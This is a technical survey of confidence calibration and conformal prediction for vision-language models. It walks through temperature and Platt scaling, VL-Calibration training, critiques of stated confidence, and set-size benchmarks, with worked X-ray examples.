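The fitted temperature minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. Confident mistakes dominate this loss, since a correct option given a probability of 0.02 adds about 3.9 to the sum, while one given 0.9 adds only about 0.1.

Suppose a model answers twenty yes/no questions about X-rays, ten with murky images and ten with clear ones. On the murky images, the logit of its answer is always 2 higher than that of the other answer, which gives a softmax probability of 0.88, and the model gets seven right. On the clear images, the gap is 4, the probability is 0.98, and it gets nine right. The loss is 0.57 at $T = 1$. Raising the temperature to about 1.98 reduces the loss to its minimum of 0.47 and lowers the two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.88.

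Those values are much closer to the accuracies of 0.70 and 0.90, but neither is exact, because the murky images alone would need a temperature of 2.36 and the clear ones 1.82, and a single $T$ must fall between the two.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can also change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose two questions have four options each. On the first, the top logit is 1 above the second-highest and far above the other two. On the second, it is 2.2 above each of the other three. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75 at $T = 1$, but 0.62 and 0.50 at $T = 2$, so the order reverses. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly, although the fitting procedure does not directly optimize it.

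In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of vision-language models on MMBench, most of all for the models that started with the worst calibration. They also had a GPT model propose variants of the words just before the answer, such as "This answer might be:" in place of "Answer:", and kept the variants with good accuracy and low ECE. Combining temperature scaling with the new prompts sometimes worked better than either method alone.

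"Temperature" is also the name of a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Dang and colleagues varied this setting from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the ECE of stated confidence barely changed for most models. They concluded that "simple temperature scaling" is not a general solution, but they had not fitted a temperature to labelled answers, so their result is little evidence about the method described here.

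### Platt scaling

Temperature scaling needs a logit for every option. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, needs only one score per answer, so it also works on stated confidence. It converts the confidence $p$ to log-odds, $\ell(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is right:

$$q = \sigma\big(a\,\ell(p) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

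The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the confidences, and the intercept $b$ moves them all up or down. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.76, and 0.74 becomes 0.56. As long as $a$ is positive, the ranking of the answers by confidence stays the same, so AUROC does too. For questions with two options, temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling differ on very hard questions. With four options, no temperature can bring the top probability below 0.25, because the four probabilities add up to 1. Platt scaling can go lower, which is useful when a model does worse than chance on some kind of question. But it doesn't give probabilities for the other options, so it can't be used for the pneumothorax calculation.

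### Combining softmax and stated confidence

Since a model's softmax probability and its stated confidence often disagree, Dang and colleagues extended Platt scaling to use both. Their method computes five features for each answer:

- the log-odds of its softmax probability;
- the log-odds of its stated confidence;
- the log-odds of an agreement score, $\exp(-|p - s|^2/\tau)$, which is 1 when the softmax probability $p$ and the stated confidence $s$ are equal and falls as they diverge;
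- the gap between the two largest softmax probabilities;
- the negative entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is higher when they concentrate on few options.

A logistic regression combines the features into a probability that the answer is right. Its weights can't be negative, so a higher value of any feature never lowers the result. (The same isn't true of the two confidences themselves. If the softmax probability is 0.3, raising the stated confidence from 0.9 to 1.0 increases one feature and reduces the agreement score.)

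A final step adds a constant $\delta$ to the log-odds of every answer to make average confidence equal accuracy. For example, a shift of −0.98 lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.60 and a confidence of 0.95 to 0.88.

For GPT-4o on MMStar, ECE was 0.284 for the softmax probability, 0.217 for stated confidence and 0.077 for the combined score. The next table gives average results for MiniCPM-V-2.6, InternVL2.5-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

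| Benchmark | ECE, softmax | ECE, combined | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MMBench | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AI2D | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ConBench | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MMStar | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

ECE falls on every benchmark, with the largest drops where it was highest. AUROC, which measures ranking power, barely changes on the first five benchmarks, and GPT-4o's AUROC on MMStar falls slightly, from 0.740 to 0.729. AUROC changes more on MMMU-Pro, but the combined score still ranks answers worse there than stated confidence alone, which had an average AUROC of 0.70. The combined score is better seen as a safeguard for a user who doesn't know whether to trust the softmax probability or the stated confidence.

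The comparison also matches a score fitted on labelled answers against two unfitted scores. Ordinary Platt scaling of the softmax probability would have lowered ECE too, so these figures don't show how much the extra features add.

The final step, making average confidence equal accuracy, requires knowing the model's accuracy on the data where it will be used. Dang and colleagues estimate this accuracy from a labelled validation set. They argue that a constant shift suits a common situation in which new questions are harder overall but the easy ones still rank above the hard ones. Even if they are right, a hospital that moves the model to a new scanner can't calculate the shift until someone has labelled images from that scanner. If it keeps the old value, the confidences will be too high by an unknown amount.

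### Training the model to state better confidence

Rescaling adjusts a score after the model has produced it, whereas training can give the score new information. Xiao, Xu and Gan (April 2026) presented the most developed version of the training approach for vision-language models in *VL-Calibration*. A wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about an image the model read correctly, and they argue that a single confidence score mixes the two. They therefore train the model to describe the image, reason, answer, and then give two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning.

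The visual score $v$ and the reasoning score $r$ are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then combined using the harmonic mean, $c = 2vr/(v+r)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. If the reasoning score is 0.9 but the visual score is 0.3, the confidence is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.60.

Training is by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and learns to favour those with a higher reward. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

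$$R = y - 2\,(c - y)^2 - 0.4\,(v - S)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence $c$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the term's expected value before weighting is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest at $c = p$. The model therefore does best on this term when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

The third term needs a target $S$ for the visual score, but no dataset has labels for whether a model saw an image correctly. Xiao and colleagues therefore construct $S$ from the model's own probabilities. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description came from the image rather than from expectations about what such images usually contain. They also measure the entropy of those probabilities, since a model can use the image and still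 be uncertain what it shows. $S$ is high when the change is large and the entropy is low. When an answer is wrong, the training also puts a heavier penalty on the words in its description that have the least visual support.

The weight of 2 on the Brier term can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than a real attempt. For a model whose confidence equals its probability $p$ of being correct, the first two terms have an expected value of $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. Accuracy rose in training, so the model evidently didn't adopt this strategy on a large scale, but anyone reusing the reward on harder questions should check for it.

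Xiao and colleagues trained several models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested the two main ones on thirteen benchmarks, most of them mathematical. RLCR, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, trains a single confidence score with a similar reward.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.516 | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 0.704 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
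| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.610 | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.071 | 0.764 |

The AUROC column is the most important because rescaling the confidence scores could not have raised AUROC. Before training, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After training, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about three times in four. Part of the fall in ECE came from better accuracy, which rose by 21 points in the smaller model. That rise alone closes much of the gap between accuracy and an overconfident score.

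Asking for two scores barely improved calibration by itself. When Xiao and colleagues split the confidence but left out the visual target, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.164, compared with 0.167 for RLCR. Adding the target reduced it to 0.121, and adding penalties on unsupported words reduced it to 0.098.

The trained model's confidence also depends on whether it sees an image. On questions from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems, its average confidence was 0.834 with the image and 0.218 without it. The untrained model's confidence fell only from 0.926 to 0.698.

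Results were worse on MMMU-Pro, the expert-level benchmark. The smaller model's ECE there was still 0.335 after training, hardly better than the 0.340 of the best earlier method, and the larger model's was 0.220. Training took about 240 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 processors for the smaller model and 450 for the larger, while fitting a temperature takes seconds. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

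### Whether stated confidence reflects the reasoning

In September 2026, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* challenged these results. Its tests suggest that training with VL-Calibration can make stated confidence even less sensitive to the reasoning behind an answer.

In the first test, the researchers kept the image and question fixed and replaced either the image description, the reasoning or the answer in the model's written response with an alternative. They compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores before and after the swap using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. They counted a divergence of 0.1 or less as practically no change. The ranges below are for the 4B model on four maths benchmarks.

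| Part replaced | Little or no change, untrained | Little or no change, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Some of this is defensible, because the model could still see the image and so had reason to disregard a false description. Also, if both versions of an answer were wrong, its confidence should have been low for both. A second test avoids having two wrong versions by comparing a correct version of each part with one that contains a single planted error. Averaged over the three parts, the trained 4B model's confidence was only 0.053 higher for the correct version, down from 0.059 before training. For the 8B model, the difference fell from 0.084 to 0.065.

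The researchers also blocked each model from accessing its earlier text when it stated its confidence. On average, this lowered the untrained 4B model's confidence by 0.043 and raised the trained model's by 0.012. More than half of the trained model's responses contained a phrase expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence did not systematically fall afterwards.

These findings are compatible with the good ECE and AUROC, because base rates learned for different kinds of image and question can by themselves give a calibrated score that ranks answers fairly well. That would also explain why removing the image had a large effect and replacing its description had little. Such a score is still useful in the expected-cost rule for a department that sees a steady flow of similar images, but it is much less useful for catching an error on a kind of question the model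 usually gets right.

The evidence comes mainly from maths problems and two sizes of one model family, and it covers only stated confidence. Softmax computes a separate probability for each option letter, so the number depends on which answer is chosen. This is one reason to start from softmax probabilities where they are available, though it doesn't make them accurate.

### The limits of a global repair

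A temperature fitted on one kind of question can make confidence less accurate on another. In Erol's tests, SmolVLM2 was overconfident in its short answers, and the temperature that corrected this would have lowered its confidence in captions, which was already too low. A user can't tell from the rescaled probability that the questions have changed.

Even on the same kind of data, the probabilities can be badly wrong for one group of patients when the average error is low. Suppose 1,000 X-ray answers all have a repaired confidence of 0.96 and 960 are right, so ECE is zero. Suppose also that 900 of the images show adults, with 98% of answers right, and 100 show children, with 78% right. The 0.95 threshold accepts all the answers. Each answer about a child then has an expected cost of 0.22 × 20 = 4.4, when referral would have cost 1. Fitting a separate temperature for children would help, but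 only if someone had thought to separate them and had enough labelled images to do it.

High thresholds make the shortage of labels worse, because only answers near the threshold are useful for checking whether it is set correctly. If 95 of 100 such answers are right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 91%. At that rate, the average loss from an accepted answer is 1.8, nearly twice the loss from a referral.

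Finally, rescaling can't help a model that gives every answer the same confidence. If that confidence is a well-calibrated 0.70, accepting an answer has an expected cost of 6, so the department refers every image, at a cost of 1 each. If a score identified half of the images on which the model was right 98% of the time, the department could accept those answers and refer the rest, and this better ranking alone would reduce the average cost to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

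## The case for conformal prediction sets

Recalibrating a model's softmax probabilities gives the user no bound on how wrong they still are. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved that for questions with two possible answers, Platt scaling and its variants can't guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data, even with unlimited labelled examples. Sorting answers into bins and reporting each bin's accuracy can guarantee it, but then every answer in a bin gets the same confidence.

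Conformal prediction guarantees only how often its sets contain the correct answer, not the accuracy of each probability. This guarantee needs just a finite number of labelled questions and would hold even for a model as badly calibrated on medical questions as LLaVA-Med.

Supporters also argue that a set is closer to what a clinician needs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose patient probably has a stomach ache but who still has to rule out stomach cancer. A single diagnosis with a probability attached doesn't rule out the cancer. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares the set to a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could plausibly explain a patient's symptoms.

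### From labelled questions to a prediction set

The original method, full conformal prediction, fits a model for every candidate answer. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* notes that this takes far too much computation for large models. Nearly everyone now uses split conformal prediction, a four-step method that leaves the model unchanged and uses labelled questions only to choose a cut-off.

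1. Choose a score function $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly option $y$ fits question $x$. The simplest is LAC, short for least ambiguous classifier, which is 1 minus the softmax probability of the option: $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$.
2. Take $n$ labelled questions that the model did not see in training, and compute the score of the right answer to each.
3. Sort these scores and find the cut-off $\hat{q}$, the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept.
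4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most $\hat{q}$:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \leq \hat{q} \,\}$$

Many papers describe step 3 as taking the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil / n$ quantile of the scores, which is the same thing.

Suppose a user has nineteen labelled questions with four options each, and the LAC scores of the right answers, in order, are

0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.96, 0.99.

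A score of 0.01 means the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.99. On the last four questions, the right answer had a probability of 0.20 or less, so the model must have chosen a different answer.

For a hit rate of 90%, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. The 18th smallest score is 0.96, so the user keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.04. If the model gives options A, B, C and D of a new question probabilities of 0.93, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, the prediction set is {A, B}.

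The same nineteen scores give other cut-offs for other hit rates.

| Hit rate | Rank $k$ | Cut-off | Lowest probability kept | Set for the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | {A} |
| 90% | 18 | 0.96 | 0.04 | {A, B} |
| 95% | 19 | 0.99 | 0.01 | {A, B, C, D} |
| 99% | 20 | none | 0 | {A, B, C, D} |

For a hit rate of 99%, the formula sets the threshold at the 20th smallest score, but nineteen labelled questions give only nineteen scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) adds an infinite score to the end of the list, so the set contains every option, which keeps the guarantee but makes the set useless. Avoiding this takes at least 9 labelled questions for a hit rate of 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

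For the chest X-ray with probabilities of 0.74, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02, the 90% cut-off keeps the first three options. Pneumothorax, with a probability of only 0.04, stays on the list for the doctor to rule out.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the new question with the labelled ones. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the right answers to the labelled questions, and $s_{n+1}$ the score of the right answer to the new one. We can't compute $s_{n+1}$ without knowing which answer is right, but we know how likely it is to hold each rank among the $n+1$ scores.

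The proof assumes that the $n+1$ questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Questions drawn independently from one source meet this condition. The scores are then exchangeable too, because the same fixed score function is applied to each question. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states this step as a lemma.

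If no two scores are equal, the $n+1$ scores can fall in $(n+1)!$ orders, all equally likely. The score $s_{n+1}$ has any given rank in $n!$ of these orders, so the probability of each rank is $n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1)$.

The set contains the right answer exactly when $s_{n+1} \leq \hat{q}$. Since $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores, this happens exactly when $s_{n+1}$ ranks $k$-th or lower among all $n+1$. Hence

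$$P(Y \in C(X)) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \geq 1-\alpha$$

With nineteen labelled questions and $k = 18$, the probability is 18/20, or 90%. The formula adds 1 to the number of labelled questions because the new question is ranked with them. The cut-off therefore has to cover 18 of the 19 labelled questions, about 95%, to get 90% coverage on new ones.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, its calibration or the shape of the score distribution. A model that always assigned a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer would give right answers scores of 0.99 or more. The cut-off would then be at least 0.99, and the sets would still contain the right answer as often as the user asked.

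When no scores tie, the hit rate also can't exceed the target by much. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$, so the hit rate is less than $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 labelled questions and a target of 90%, it lies between 90% and 90.1%.

If the prediction set includes options whose score equals the cut-off, ties can only raise the hit rate. Some papers exclude these options by using a strict inequality, which makes no difference when scores never tie. But if a model states its confidence in round numbers, many right answers might score exactly at the cut-off, and excluding them could bring the hit rate below the target.

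More often, users lose the guarantee by choosing the score function with the same labels that set the cut-off. The score function then fits the labelled questions better than the new question, so the new question's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Tuning the score function on separate questions avoids this problem but leaves fewer labelled questions for setting the cut-off. The guarantee can also fail when new questions come from a different source, such as another hospital.

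### A softmax threshold set by labelled data

An option's LAC score is one minus its softmax probability, so a score of at most 0.96 means a probability of at least 0.04. LAC therefore applies a threshold to the softmax probability, and the conformal procedure only determines what that threshold is.

The alternative is to assume the probabilities are accurate. Someone who wants a 90% hit rate might add options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least 0.90. For the new question, A alone has a probability of 0.93, so this rule returns {A}, whereas the conformal set is {A, B}.

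The labelled questions give a reason to distrust the shorter set. On two of the nineteen, the right answer had a probability of 0.04 or 0.01, and the face-value rule would almost certainly have left it out. It would probably have left out the one at 0.10 as well, for a hit rate of 84%, or 89% if it kept that one. Nineteen questions are too few to establish that the rule falls short, but Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that its sets fell short of their intended hit rate even when the softmax probabilities had been adjusted by Platt scaling.

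Recalibration and conformal prediction both use labelled data. A user who fits a temperature uses the labels to improve the probabilities, then relies on those probabilities even for very unlikely options, where there may be few labelled examples to correct them. A user of conformal prediction uses the labels to choose the cut-off directly. The threshold of 0.04 means only that a cut-off there keeps the right answer often enough, not that an option with a probability of 0.04 is right 4% of the time.

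LAC has another advantage if the probabilities are correct. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that thresholding the true probabilities gives the smallest average set size of any method with the same hit rate. Adding an option to a set makes it longer by one and raises the chance of a hit by that option's probability. A single threshold adds the most probable options first, across all questions, so it reaches 90% overall with the fewest options.

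LAC can also return an empty set. With a target of only 50%, the cut-off in the example is the 10th smallest score, 0.10, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.90. None of the X-ray's options reaches that, so the set is empty. Sadinle and colleagues take empty sets as a sign that the user could often set a higher target. Their simplest remedy is to put the model's top answer in the empty set, which can't lower the hit rate.

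### Scores that use the whole ranking

LAC applies the same threshold to clear and ambiguous questions. To make sets adapt more to each question, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) proposed the score now known as APS (adaptive prediction sets) in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. They started from an imaginary oracle that knows the true probability of every option. To be 90% sure of including the right answer to a question, the oracle would add options from most to least probable until their total reached 0.90. A real model's probabilities aren't the true ones, so APS uses the same running total but chooses the cut-off using labelled data. In an illustration by Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets whose model probabilities add up to 93% contain the right answer 90% of the time, so the user would set the cut-off at 0.93.

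The APS score of an option is the total probability of that option and every option above it:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{j \,:\, p_j \geq p_y} p_j$$

For the new question, the APS scores are 0.93 for A, 0.98 for B, 0.99 for C and 1.00 for D, if the user breaks the tie between C and D by letter. The cut-off is the 18th smallest, or second largest, of the APS scores for the nineteen labelled questions. On fourteen of those questions the right answer had a probability above 0.5, so it was the top option and its APS score equals its probability. Two of these scores are 0.99, so the cut-off is at least 0.99, whatever the model did on the other five questions. APS therefore keeps at least three options for the new question, at least one more than LAC.

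The cut-off is so high because a right answer with a probability of 0.99 gets a score of 0.99, close to the worst possible, although the model could hardly have done better. The full version of APS avoids this by counting only a random fraction of the option's own probability:

$$s(x,y) = \rho_y + u\,p_y$$

Here $\rho_y$ is the total probability of the options ranked above $y$, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each question. The confident right answer can now score anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Suppose the random draws on the labelled questions give a cut-off of 0.97. For the new question, A's score is at most 0.93, so A is always included. B's score is $0.93 + 0.05u$, which is within the cut-off when $u$ is at most 0.8. C and D score at least 0.98, so they are always excluded. The set is {A, B} in 80% of draws and {A} in the rest.

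Randomisation brings the hit rate close to the target, but two readings of the same X-ray could produce different lists, which would be hard to justify to a patient. Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually leave the randomisation out. Azad and colleagues applied a version without it to vision-language models.

To compare the scores under ideal conditions, suppose that a model's probabilities are exactly right, labelled data are plentiful and the target coverage is 90%. Half the questions are clear, with a probability of 0.98 on the top option and the remaining 0.02 spread over the others. The other half are ambiguous, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.07.

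| Score | Average set size, clear | Average set size, murky | Average set size, all | Hit rate, clear | Hit rate, murky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 98% | 83% |
| APS without randomisation | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 98% | 93% |
| APS with randomisation | 0.92 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 90% | 90% |

LAC produces the shortest sets and meets the 90% target overall, but its sets contain the right answer for more than 90% of clear questions and fewer than 90% of murky ones. APS with randomisation meets the target on both kinds, partly by returning an empty set for 8% of the clear questions, even though the model's top answer to those was nearly certain to be right. Without randomisation, APS exceeds the target on both kinds, but its sets are longer.

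These figures depend on correct probabilities, and APS is sensitive to errors in the small ones. An image classifier with 1,000 classes gives most of them tiny probabilities, whose order is mostly chance. If some right answers sit far down that list, APS has to make all its sets long enough to reach them. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore proposed RAPS, or regularised APS, which adds a penalty for options low in the ranking:

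$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) + \lambda \max(0,\; o_y - k_{\text{reg}})$$

where $o_y$ is the option's rank and the user chooses $\lambda$ and $k_{\text{reg}}$. If $k_{\text{reg}}$ is 5, the sixth option has a penalty of $\lambda$, the seventh $2\lambda$, and so on. RAPS is one more score function, so the same guarantee applies. With one ImageNet classifier and a target of 90%, APS sets had 19 classes on average and RAPS sets had 2, and both reached the target almost exactly. A question with four options has hardly any tail to penalise, so RAPS has much less to offer there.

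### What "model-agnostic" means

Azad and colleagues, like most supporters of conformal prediction, call it model-agnostic, and its guarantee doesn't depend on which model is used. The method needs no access to the model's weights, no retraining, and little more extra computation than sorting a list. The score can be any function of the question and the option, so a user of a model that returns only text could use 1 minus the model's stated confidence in each option. The same procedure works for another model, but a cut-off such as 0.96 applies only to one model and one prompt, and a user who changes either needs to compute the scores again.

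Unlike coverage, set size depends on how good the scores are. Angelopoulos and Bates use pure noise as the extreme case. If every option of a four-option question gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, the 90% cut-off is close to 0.9 and each option is included nine times in ten. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time and have 3.6 options on average. With the same procedure and guarantee, a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 1 would return only that answer.

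Real models fall between these extremes, depending on how well the score separates right options from wrong ones. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, add that the scores can be unstable. They fitted many slightly different versions of one image classifier and found that these could return different sets for the same photograph, even though the guarantee covers each version.

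A user could also guarantee a hit rate with sets of one fixed size, by using labelled questions to find how many top options are enough, but clear questions would then get as many options as unclear ones. Kumar and colleagues compared fixed sets with LAC sets on a text-only model, LLaMA-13B, using exam questions from sixteen subjects. The hit rate of the fixed sets fell sharply as they got shorter. Even single-option LAC sets contained the right answer close to 90% of the time in most subjects, because the method gave them mainly to questions the model could answer. This selection makes set size informative, and it comes from the model's probabilities.

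### How much the hit rate varies

The 90% guarantee is an average over the random draw of both the new questions and the labelled questions used for calibration. A hospital calibrates on a single set of labelled questions, so if that set happens to be unusually easy, the cut-off will be too low and the long-run hit rate will stay below 90% until the hospital calibrates again.

How far below depends on the number of labelled questions. For a fixed cut-off, the long-run hit rate is the share of all right answers whose score falls under it. If the labelled questions are independent draws and scores don't tie, the share of right answers that fall under any one labelled score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The hit rate is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such shares, which has a known distribution on the range from 0 to 1, the beta distribution:

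$$\text{long-run hit rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

Vladimir Vovk introduced this result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). For a target of 90%, it gives the following spread.

| Labelled questions | Distribution | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 6.5 points | 74% to 99% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 4.1 points | 81% to 97% |
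| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3.0 points | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

The nineteen questions in the example are too few for medical use because they leave an 8% chance that the long-run hit rate is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 labelled questions for most purposes. Kumar and colleagues had only about 50 for some subjects, so they averaged their results over 100 random splits of the data, but a hospital with 50 labelled images gets only one split.

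Checking the hit rate on new labelled questions adds more random variation. With 100 questions for calibration and another 100 for checking, the observed hit rate has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. If the target is 90%, an observed rate of 87% is therefore no evidence of a fault, and a rate of 93% gives little reassurance.

A user who wants more than a guarantee that holds on average can choose a stricter cut-off. With 100 labelled questions, the usual rule takes the 91st smallest score. Taking the 96th instead leaves about a 2% chance that the long-run hit rate is below 90%. The stricter cut-off makes the sets longer on every question, but the added length shrinks as the number of labelled questions grows.

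## What conformal benchmarks of vision-language models have measured

Conformal prediction gives every model roughly the same coverage, so researchers can compare models by the size of their prediction sets. If one model needs two options per question to include the right answer 90% of the time and another needs three, the first is less uncertain by this measure. Ye and colleagues compared text-only models this way, and in 2024 Kostumov and colleagues built the first such benchmark for vision-language models.

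Kostumov and colleagues tested about 20 models on five multiple-choice datasets, with six options per question. They found that the most accurate models could also have the longest prediction sets, and concluded that more accurate models are not necessarily less uncertain. Sets tended to be shorter in models with larger language-model components. Ye and colleagues had found that larger text-only models sometimes had longer sets, and that instruction tuning tended to lengthen sets. Other work links instruction tuning to higher softmax confidence, so a model can become more confident and still need longer sets.

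### Set sizes from easy questions to hard ones

Azad and colleagues released a broader benchmark in September 2025 and published it in Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics series, in March 2026. It covers 18 models, all small or since superseded. They could read the option probabilities for 16 models but had to use a substitute for the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each of six datasets, they used half the questions to set the cut-off for a 90% target and the other half to test the sets.

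The table averages the published results over the 16 models. MathVision contains maths problems with diagrams or graphs, and WorldMedQA-V contains medical exam questions with clinical images.

| Dataset | Options, at most | Accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size | LAC coverage | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 5 | 74% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 91% | 97% |
| AI2D | 6 | 67% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 90% | 97% |
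| MMMU | 5 | 46% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 91% | 93% |
| WorldMedQA-V | 6 | 46% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 92% | 94% |
| MathVision | 6 | 25% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 90% | 89% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 21% | 8.3 | 8.4 | 91% | 91% |

On ScienceQA, the LAC sets are small enough to be useful. InternVL3-8B's sets averaged 1.0 options with 92% coverage, mainly because the model answered 90% of the questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro, LAC sets typically excluded fewer than two of the ten options. LLaVA-1.5-7B's sets averaged 9.2 options, while random scores would give about nine at this coverage target. Its accuracy was 11%, so its probabilities contained almost no information about the answer, which conformal prediction can't supply.

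The medical results are only a little better. Llama 4 Scout had the shortest LAC sets on WorldMedQA-V, averaging 2.8 options. Most models averaged about four of the six options, which would leave a doctor with most of the possible diagnoses still to consider.

Azad and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and set size. If they pooled the datasets, part of this correlation comes from differences between datasets, because MMMU-Pro is both the hardest and the one with the most options. Averaging each model's published results over the same six datasets removes these differences and still gives a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and LAC set size across the 16 models. Average set size therefore ranks these models almost exactly as accuracy does, which limits its value as a separate measure.

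### Low entropy and long sets

Azad and colleagues also measured the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when the options share it equally. They treated lower entropy as better uncertainty quantification. By that standard, Gemma 3 27B was the best of the 16 models, with an average entropy of 0.071, but its accuracy was 54%.

An entropy that low requires near-certainty. For a top probability $p$, the smallest possible entropy comes from putting the rest on as few options as possible, and with natural logarithms it is never less than $2\log 2 \times (1-p)$. Averaging over questions gives

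$$\text{average confidence} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\bar{H}}{2\log 2} = 1 - \frac{0.071}{1.386} \approx 0.95$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy. (If the published entropies are in bits, the bound is higher still.) ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the average ECE of Gemma 3 27B on these datasets must be at least 0.40. On MMMU-Pro, where its entropy was 0.121 and its accuracy 27%, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 0.64. A user who took Gemma's probabilities at face value would expect about one error in twenty answers and get nearly one in two.

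Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread across the options, not on which option is right. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of language models that look up documents before answering, makes this objection to entropy in general, noting that swapping the probabilities among the options leaves entropy the same but can change a right answer into a wrong one. Low entropy is good only if accuracy is high enough to justify it.

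Pairing models of similar accuracy shows how poorly entropy matches set size.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Lowest possible average confidence | LAC set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.071 | 0.95 | 3.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57% | 0.612 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 0.181 | 0.87 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43% | 1.380 | no useful bound | 4.0 |

In both pairs, the model with far lower entropy has longer sets. Gemma's sets are long because it gave the right answer a tiny probability on many calibration questions. To reach 90% coverage, the cut-off has to be low enough to include such answers, and it then includes wrong options too. LAC thus corrects for Gemma's overconfidence without anyone having to measure it. The sets can't fix a poor ranking of the options, though, and 3.7 options is a long list for questions that mostly have four to six.

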